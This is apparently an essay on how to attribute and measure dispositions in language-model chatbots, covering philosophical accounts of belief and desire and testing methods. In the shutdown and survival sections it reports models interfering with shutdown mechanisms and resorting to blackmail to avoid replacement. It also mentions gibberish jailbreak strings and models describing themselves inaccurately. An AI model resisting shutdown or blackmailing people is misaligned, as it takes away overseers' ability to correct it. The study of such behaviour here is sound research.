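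To avoid triviality, a claim about a disposition has to name its range of conditions, such as "when users ask for help and don't ask for insults". Like any claim about typical runs, it must also state how much weight each condition has, and the choice can reverse the verdict even if everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose careful tests of the rude model and a rival produced these invented figures:

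| | Insults when the system prompt forbids them | Insults when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rude model | 0.1% of answers | 60% of answers |
| Rival model | 3% of answers | 3% of answers |

Suppose also that half of the companies that use these models forbid insults, and that these are the large companies, with 98% of all conversations. If every conversation has equal weight, the rude model's rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 1.3%, which is less than half the rival's 3%. If every company has equal weight, the rude model's rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 30%, which is ten times the rival's.

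Both weightings are defensible. Someone estimating how many people a model will insult should count conversations. A developer deciding whether to warn its customers about the model should count companies, since each company has to write a system prompt. The two models have the same average when conversations without a ban get about 5% of the weight. Because a single average hides the choice of weights, reporting the two rates separately lets readers apply their own.

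### The weights as the bearer

In the examples so far, we attributed the disposition to "the model", but a chatbot has several parts, and the disposition might belong to one of them or to the whole. Lewis noticed a similar choice with a yellow disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came near it. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to produce the sensation together. The choice usually doesn't matter, but it does if coming near the disc would change Lewis but not the disc, because then only his disposition is finkish.

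What counts as the stimulus for a chatbot's behaviour depends on whether we attribute the disposition to the weights or to the whole chatbot. If we attribute it to the weights, the system prompt is part of the input, and a ban on insults in that prompt masks any disposition the weights have to produce them. If we attribute it to the chatbot the shop offers, the ban is part of the chatbot, as packing is part of a parcel but not of the glass inside.

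The weights are an obvious candidate for what has the disposition, since they stay fixed in use and every copy is identical. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat language models themselves as the possible holders of beliefs and desires, and examine their internal representations and dispositions to act. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that we are talking to the model when we use a chatbot. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his reasons: a model is an abstract function that nobody ever has to run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to be described coherently.

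These are better reasons to deny that the model is a conversation partner than to deny that it has dispositions. A glass can be fragile without changing or responding to anybody. We should also expect behaviour to vary with context if the weights have many dispositions, each with its own conditions. But this variation is a reason against describing the weights with a single word such as "rude" or "kind".

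### A character that the model plays

If a user asks a polite chatbot to write a quarrel between two pirates, the weights produce insults, but the chatbot has not insulted the user. We naturally attribute the rudeness to the pirates rather than the assistant. Murray Shanahan and others have described language models as able to play a very wide range of characters, and on this view the helpful assistant is also one of those characters.

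Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, an article published by Anthropic. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while it trains to predict text, because predicting what people write requires modelling their beliefs and aims. Further training then refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They think one can predict much of a chatbot's behaviour from the Assistant's traits, even if it would be a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to the underlying model.

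Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how training on a narrow task affects other behaviour. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give each answer. Somebody who secretly puts flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, but somebody who does so on request is only following instructions. They also mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers are unlikely to have trained it to claim this, but a human character might say it.

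The results on insecure code are stronger evidence than the blazer, because the explanation accounts for a difference between two kinds of training. But even if training examples affect a model through its picture of a character, that character may not account for everything the chatbot does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and describe several possibilities. The underlying model might have goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might have no goals and merely simulate characters. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas. If training rewarded long conversations, for example, the mechanism might learn to switch to whichever persona keeps the user talking. The chatbot would then be disposed to prolong conversations even though none of its personas wanted to.

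One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant doesn't write. The prompt was an unfinished message in which a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless maths problem if a coin came up heads and a harmful programming task if it came up tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its further training, the same model usually gave each outcome about half the probability across many versions of this test. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which view is right. But the result shows that a preference can appear outside the Assistant's own lines, so a tester who wants to know about the weights should look at more than the Assistant's answers.

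Some failures belong more clearly to the weights than to the Assistant character. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make certain models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the model that spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, and compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. They doubt that the model is portraying an Assistant whom gibberish can persuade. If they are right, the tendency to comply when a request contains such a string belongs to the weights and is only weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

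### A running conversation

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that our conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers favours a thread, a series of runs of single models in which each run takes over the conversation from the one before. The partner can't be a particular machine, because a service may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. One run of a single model may not last for the whole conversation, because some services switch models partway through.

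Some dispositions fit this candidate well. If a customer persuades the shop's chatbot to trade insults as a game, the text of the game makes further insults likely. The weights and system prompt stay the same, and other customers are unaffected. The disposition lasts only as long as that text remains in the input.

Jonathan Birch objects that such a conversation has no lasting partner, only the illusion of one. Each step, he argues, is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, connected to the next only by a written record. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than a record connects the steps. When a model processes a token, it stores intermediate results that it uses for all later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

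Their reply shows that the steps are closely connected while the stored results last. But the software can recompute these results from the text and the weights, so Birch could answer that they add nothing to what the record and the model already determine. The dispute matters more for whether a mind persists through the conversation than for dispositions, because a record and fixed weights are enough to make the next insult likely.

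In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the character in the exchange between the user and one or more models, each trying to predict the other, and not inside any model. They therefore think Birch looks for it in the wrong place. They argue that it is at least plausible that such a character has a mind, because attributing beliefs and desires to it lets us predict the conversation efficiently. They compare the character in this respect to a glider in the Game of Life.

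Keeling and Street accept that we can sometimes predict behaviour from the desires of a character that has no mind of its own. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons, we can predict much of the game from what the queen wants. But the game involves only two minds, because the players' beliefs and desires explain it more simply than four sets would, one for each player and character. Their case for chatbots therefore depends on there being no equally good explanation in terms of a mind that plays the character, which someone who thinks the underlying model has its own goals would dispute.

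### The deployed system

The shop's customers deal with the whole deployed system, including the weights, the system prompt and any filters. Suppose the shop adds a filter that replaces every insulting answer with an apology. The claim "it tends to insult people who ask for help" then has a different truth value for different bearers:

| Bearer | Is the claim true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if the range includes prompts without a ban | They produce insults when nothing forbids them |
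| The character that the shop's system prompt sets up | No | It is polite in nearly all the shop's conversations |
| The conversation with the insult game | Yes | Its earlier text makes more insults likely |
| The deployed system | No | The filter stops the insults before customers see them |

The shop could truthfully advertise its chatbot as polite, even though a rival that downloaded the same weights could truthfully complain that they are rude. Removing the filter and the ban would change the shop's chatbot without changing the weights.

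The verdict on the character is the least certain, because the ban might make the model portray either a polite assistant or a rude one who is following orders. Both would sound the same to customers who ask for help. But if the chatbot also writes notes about customers for the staff, we should expect the rude assistant to insult customers in those notes.

### What belief and desire require

The claim that the model wants to offend people is stronger than the claim that it tends to insult them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares what different theories of belief and desire require. On what it calls narrow dispositionalism, having a belief or desire consists in having the right dispositions to act and to form other mental states. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were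 true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so we have to look at the whole pattern of behaviour to attribute either one. Suppose a user tells the rude model that she enjoys insults and finds politeness offensive. If the model believed her and wanted to offend her, it would become polite, whereas a model that merely had a habit of insulting people would carry on. However many insults the second model produced, it would not have a desire to offend on Stalnaker's account.

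Interpretationists such as Dennett reach similar verdicts by asking whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes sense of its behaviour. Wide dispositionalism also requires the system to be disposed to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds this view of belief, would treat a system with all the other dispositions but no experiences as a borderline case. On a related theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system without feelings couldn't want anything.

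Representationalists such as Fodor require inner representations that cause behaviour largely as everyday psychology would lead us to expect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some existing systems meet even this requirement. Their main example is a set of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that keeps a file in English of the agent's observations, plans and goals. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went around town inviting the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans.

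The agent combined the sentence about the party with what it had observed to work out a plan, which is how a goal is supposed to function. This distinguishes the sentence from a mere instruction, such as the rule about the queen that Cummins's chess program executes without believing. The example also supports treating the deployed system as the bearer of the disposition, because the same weights with a different file would not have produced an agent interested in a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make their claim about agents with such files, not about language models alone. They also acknowledge that a theory which defines belief by the detailed organization of the human mind might exclude these agents.

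### Sceptical objections

Some sceptics compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends this view against the objection that models write new sentences. A simple program that swaps names in existing sentences could turn a line about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is new, false and meaningful, but its meaning comes from the people who wrote the original words.

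Lederman and Mahowald think invented names are a harder problem. If a model makes up a name for something it has just created, nobody has used the name for that thing before, so its reference can't come from earlier texts. The reference would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to that thing. An interpretationist can accept that the model has this intention, because attributing it explains the behaviour well. A representationalist would first want to find an inner state with the right content. In either case, the comparison with libraries doesn't count against dispositions in general, because things without beliefs can have them, as when a photocopier is disposed to jam.

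Another objection is that observers may only be imagining the beliefs and desires. Users in the 1960s credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding and sympathy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare finding a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model might only produce a stronger illusion.

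They are right that a lasting impression is not enough, but interpretationists have a stricter test. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett attributes beliefs to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. ELIZA fails this test because anyone who has read its short script can predict its replies without mentioning beliefs. Nobody has such a script for a large language model, so the attribution may pass for now, though a better account of the mechanism could overturn it.

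Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that we will eventually have to decide whether they are. That is true if we want to know whether we can wrong a chatbot by frustrating its desires. But a quasi-desire is enough to predict whether the chatbot will insult the next customer, provided we say what has the quasi-desire and under what conditions.

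## Measuring a model's disposition across prompts and settings

To predict whether a chatbot will insult the next customer, we need to know how strongly it tends to do so, and under what conditions. One conversation can't tell us either. A tester can find out in six steps:

1. Name what has the disposition, such as the weights or the deployed chatbot, and the conditions the claim covers.
2. Write many prompts that fit those conditions, varying the wording, the order of any options and the format of the answer.
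3. Run each prompt several times, even at temperature 0, because server load can change the answer.
4. Work out how much of the variation in the results comes from the model, from the prompts and from chance.
5. List other explanations of the results, and run tests in which they would lead to different behaviour.
6. Predict what the model will do with new prompts, and then try them.

### Two models that both average 4%

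Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model insults users who ask for help when nothing forbids insults. She writes 20 versions of a request for help and runs each one 50 times. The model insults the user in 40 of the 1,000 runs, or 4%.

Suppose a model receives twenty versions of a prompt, each from fifty users, and insults 4% of the users overall. It might be equally likely to insult users whichever version they send, or it might insult 40% of those who send either of two versions and nobody who sends the other eighteen. Counting the insults for each version helps distinguish these patterns. Under the first, there should be about two insults per version, and probably no more than a few versions without any. Under the second, there would be eighteen versions without any.

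If the tester had run each version only once, she could hardly have told these models apart. She would have had a 44% chance of seeing no insults from the steady model and a 36% chance of seeing none from the uneven one. Running a single version 1,000 times could have misled her even more. With the uneven model, she would probably have picked a harmless version and concluded, by the 3/n rule, that the rate of insults was below 0.3%. That would be correct for the version she picked but not for requests for help in general.

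We can also compare the models by the share of variance that comes from the wording. If an insult counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the variance over all runs is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for both models. For the uneven model, 0.0144 of this is variance between the versions' average rates, and the other 0.024 is chance variation between runs of the same version. The wording therefore accounts for 37.5% of the variance in the uneven model and none in the steady one.

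This affects how far the tester can generalise. If the twenty versions are a random sample of the ways people ask for help, the standard error of the uneven model's 4% is

√(0.0144/20 + 0.024/1,000),

or about 2.7 percentage points. A tester who treated the runs as 1,000 independent requests would calculate only 0.6 points. Repeating the same twenty versions more often would hardly help. But 200 versions with five runs each, which is also 1,000 runs, would reduce the error to about one point.

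The tester should also read the two versions that led to insults. If both mention that the user has asked before, she can write new pairs of requests that differ only in that remark. If the insults appear only when the remark is included, she has found a condition of the disposition and can use it to predict new cases. If not, something else about the two versions, such as their length, must be responsible.

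### Answers that depend on the scale more than the question

Researchers often give language models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and report the scores as the model's personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined whether such scores measure the traits they are named after. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task for measuring one trait. Five came from a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits, for which they also had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through choices between gambles.

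On the neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Psychologists call items that raise the score forward-keyed and items that lower it reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, but someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both.

Meyer and colleagues describe a respondent's answer x to an item with the equation

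x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias b is a tendency towards the high or low end of the scale whatever the item is about, and ε is random noise.

Over many items the noise averages out, so the average forward-keyed answer is θ + b and the average reverse-keyed answer is 2m − θ + b. We can estimate the trait by adding half the difference between these averages to m. To estimate the bias, we take half their sum and subtract m. Here are two imaginary respondents:

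| Respondent | Average forward-keyed answer | Average reverse-keyed answer | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, without response bias | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Agrees with nearly everything | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both of them the same high score for neuroticism.

The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait θ, those with high forward-keyed averages have low reverse-keyed averages, so the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in the bias b, both averages rise and fall together and ρ is positive. When θ and b are independent, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, and the variance of each average is the sum of those two variances. Bias therefore accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance in each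 average.

For neuroticism, the correlation ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so the share due to bias was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, that share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the correlations slightly and the models' share to 78–87%.

The bias also made questionnaires look more reliable than they were. Psychologists usually trust a scale more if answers to its items are consistent. The models' answers were very consistent on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but this consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

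Choices between gambles had the same problem as the questionnaires. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B looks like a risk-taker, so the tester has to make option A the risky one in half the choices.

### What the variation between models leaves out

A large share for response bias doesn't show that the models lack the trait, because these percentages describe differences between models. If all 56 models had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and differed only in response bias, bias would account for 100% of the variation, even though every model was very agreeable.

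Meyer and colleagues also report that the models' estimated trait values cluster near the midpoint of the scale for every trait they measured. This is evidence against a strong trait shared by all the models, which would have moved the whole cluster away from the midpoint. But a model that gives the same number to every item gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, the midpoint, whatever it does elsewhere. A value near the midpoint may therefore mean only that the questionnaire failed to detect anything. Some items, such as one about liking parties, hardly apply to a language model.

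Other surveys have found that many models give some of the same answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six developers a survey with 119 possible positions on matters such as human nature and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of these positions. On a separate questionnaire, they described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do on average, and differed less from each other than people do. An analysis of the variation between models would miss this agreement, whether it comes from shared opinions or a shared habit of answering.

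Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect that the gloomy answers come partly from the training that follows next-token prediction. They compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after this training. The earlier version rated the world's goodness, safety and aliveness within the human range, and the later version rated all three lower. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it isn't conclusive.

We also can't assume that the figure of 81–90% applies to the chatbots most people use. Of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, 46 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Only ten were proprietary, although some of the most widely used models are proprietary. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate of the variance. The gap between a proprietary model's scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was usually smaller than the other models' gap, but larger than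 the average person's.

The results are strong evidence against ranking models by their scores on a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire. They are not evidence that models have no dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding this. A stable response bias is a disposition. If a model regularly chooses the high end of a scale whatever the question, we can predict its next answer, although we would be wrong to call the model anxious.

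### How much depends on the persona

Another approach is to look at how models answer ordinary questions. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge each other's answers to questions from an internet forum. The judge received two answers and a list of criteria for a quality such as kindness, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers didn't show the criteria to the models writing the answers or tell the judges which model had written each one. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if it chose a different answer when the order changed.

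The scores give more weight to judges that score well themselves. If T_ij is how strongly judge i favours the answers of model j, the scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij.

This assumes that a kind model judges kindness well, and the same may not hold for other traits. Chang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at judging plain speech.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's tendencies persist when it plays different characters. They gave five models five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. They attributed 79% of the variance in the 25 kindness scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and took the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

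The 79% is not purely an effect of the personas. Chang and colleagues first averaged each model's scores over its five personas. The variance of these averages is the model's share, and everything else counts as the persona's. This can be misleading if a persona affects different models differently, as in an invented example:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
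| Model B | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Both models average 5, so the calculation would attribute all the variance to the personas. But each persona also averages 5, so the persona alone wouldn't predict the score. The 79% attributed to persona therefore includes any such interaction between model and persona. Both shares also depend on which models and personas the researchers chose. If all five personas had been variations on a helpful assistant, the model's share would probably have been larger.

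The figures of 81–90% and 79% look alike, but they answer different questions:

| | Meyer and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | 56 models without personas | 5 models with 5 personas each |
| What they measured | Answers to personality questionnaires | Kindness of answers to everyday questions, judged by models |
| How they divided the variance | 81–90% response bias, 10–19% trait | 79% persona, 21% model |

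A model's response bias helps distinguish it from other models, so in a study like EigenBench it would count towards the model's share. None of the 56 models had a persona, so changes of persona can't explain any of the variance among them. The two results are compatible, and neither measures how strong any particular model's disposition is.

EigenBench also shows why testers should vary the source of their prompts. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher for kindness than Grok 4 on the forum questions (1478 to 1468), but Grok 4 scored much higher on prompts that volunteers had written to a chatbot (1559 to 1403).

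### What models report about themselves and what they do

Chang and colleagues also asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 rated itself 7 but came sixth in the judged comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third.

A mismatch like this might come from asking about human traits that don't fit language models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers fell into five groups, which he called responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

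For comparison, he collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all of them.

The models described themselves very consistently over the 30 repetitions, but their descriptions hardly matched their behaviour. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, when it could have been as high as 0.55 to 0.78 even with imperfectly reliable human ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even this could be chance. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, although people and the judging models agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

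Repeating a question many times can therefore give a precise measurement of the wrong thing. Using a second model to check the answer may not help either. For responsiveness, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judging models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Contreras calls this difference suggestive rather than established, but it is still a reason for caution about EigenBench, which uses models as judges. Chang and colleagues compared those judges with seven people and found that the models' judgments differed from people's about as much as people's differed from each other's, but some of the seven were co-authors of the study.

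*The Personality Illusion* (2025) also reports that models' behaviour does not match their stated traits in tasks that test honesty, risk-taking and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. They contrast the models' self-ratings as precise and kind with the known tendency of such systems to invent facts and flatter users. Contreras's evidence is more direct because he measured self-description and behaviour in the same models.

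### Did the models want to survive?

The most debated case is a shutdown experiment by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer and, partway through, told them in a message that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown.

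The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have had conflicting instructions and given priority to the maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish between these explanations by repeating the experiment with different instructions, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

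| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing a shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

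The model complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't interfere in all the others. Trying to hand in its answers early, or just looking around the computer first, also counted as not complying. The researchers had also noticed that the model sometimes stopped and did nothing because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown, so their clearer instructions told it what had priority and to keep asking for problems.

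With the same clear instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task. In the version with the simple advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning supported the second explanation. In every run where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its work. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this experiment better than a survival drive did.

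Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the interference but did not end it. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their version of the experiment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording. It may also mean that the 100% figure applies only to specific wording, and that other instructions that seem just as clear to a person may not work.

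Critics objected that the original warning had been clear enough, since a person told to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not hide it. The DeepMind side replied that the problems were trivially easy and the announcement dramatic, so the model was more like an escape-room player who hears that taking the key will end the game.

Others accepted the findings but thought they confirmed the original worry. People concerned about AI have long expected capable systems to resist shutdown, because a system that is no longer running can't finish its task. They call staying in operation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. On this view, the clearer instructions merely outweighed the reasoning that leads to resistance, and would not prevent a model from using some other unwelcome means that nobody had thought to forbid.

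Defenders of the DeepMind interpretation replied that the source of the goal matters greatly. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a rule that takes priority over it. They could not rely on such a rule if the model had its own goal in every conversation. The DeepMind researchers agreed that their instructions were not a general remedy and that misread instructions can cause serious accidents.

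By then, the two sides no longer disagreed much about the cause. A researcher on the original work wrote that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that the team had never claimed it came from a general wish to survive.

The experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive in these three models, which are no longer current. Such a drive should have appeared when Gemini learned that it would be wiped. The experiments can't rule out a weak preference for staying on, because every version with full compliance included a clear instruction to shut down, which could have overridden that preference. A tester could look for one by letting the model finish its task and then offering a choice between shutting down and staying on, with no instruction either way. Another test would be a task that the model can complete only by shutting itself down.

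An unfinished task can't explain all the behaviour seen in other experiments. Most of the models Anthropic tested resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and the new model would have the same aims as the old one. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes mentioned self-preservation, but sometimes expressed distrust of the people involved or claimed that the replacement would harm the company. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models may have been following patterns in human writing or may have an aversion to harming other agents, neither of which is a motive for self-preservation.

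It is therefore best to report the behaviour separately from the motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests whether a small model chooses to continue or stop, counts a choice to continue as avoiding shutdown within the test, but not as proof of a motive. For the maths experiment, it is fair to say that these models tended to put finishing a task before allowing a shutdown when their instructions left the priority unclear. That is a disposition under stated conditions, and developers have reason to care about it whatever its cause.

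### Forecasting answers too rare to see in a test

If a model complies in all 1,000 test runs, its failure rate is probably below three in 1,000, but a chatbot that answers millions of prompts could still fail thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk at that scale from a much smaller test.

A model that gives a harmless answer to a prompt may still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour being tested. A tester can estimate it by running the prompt many times. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, the tester can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model gives each token.

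Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these follow a regular pattern. If p is the highest probability we should expect among n prompts, then −ln p falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. The following figures are invented:

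| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest probability of an insult | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% | Test |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no insults. But the probabilities of an insult on these prompts imply that a set of 100,000 would likely include one that produces an insult more than a quarter of the time.

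Small probabilities can also add up even when no prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing an insult, the chance of at least one insult is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

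Jones and colleagues also forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the unwanted answer's highest probability under any of these prompts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

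The method also fits a line to only ten probabilities, so a different sample of prompts can lead to a quite different forecast. A small test may not reach the range where the pattern holds. Deployments in the experiments had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and nobody has checked the forecasts against the billions of prompts that a popular service receives.

The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Users may start using the model for something new, or keep rewording a request until they find a version that works. The method would also fail for a hidden trigger, like the one for the flight simulator in Excel 97, because ordinary use doesn't bring people gradually closer to it. Searching for prompts that cause the behaviour can reveal such cases, but it may also turn up prompts too strange for any user to send.

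## Looking inside the model for what produces the behaviour

Tests of a model's answers can miss a hidden trigger, and the model's own account of how it works isn't reliable either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the sum 36 + 59. One set of internal steps estimated that the result was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

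To see the difference, they had to examine the model's activations. Millière and Buckner point out that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in a particular context. This suggests that we may not be able to read a disposition directly from the weights, even though they exist before any run. With ordinary code, static analysis can sometimes establish what the program will do with every input. Activations are easier to connect with behaviour because they belong to a particular run, but a finding about them covers only the recorded runs. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as it does when testing the model's answers.

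### Probes and steering vectors

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, the token has a list of activations, which in a large model is thousands of numbers long. Suppose for simplicity that the list has only two numbers, and that a tester records it at the end of four answers:

| Answer | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 4 | 1 |
| Insulting | 6 | 3 |
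| Polite | 1 | 1 |
| Polite | 1 | 3 |

The averages are (5, 2) for the insulting answers and (1, 2) for the polite ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0), which the tester can use to detect insults and to change the model's behaviour.

A probe is a simple rule, usually fitted to many examples, that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Here the rule could be that an answer is insulting if the first number is above 3, which is halfway between the averages. To use the difference as a steering vector v, the tester changes the activations during a run from x to

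x + αv

and lets the model continue from the new numbers. With α = −1, for example, (5, 3) becomes (1, 3). If this makes insulting answers polite, and α = 1 makes polite answers insulting, the direction v influences the behaviour.

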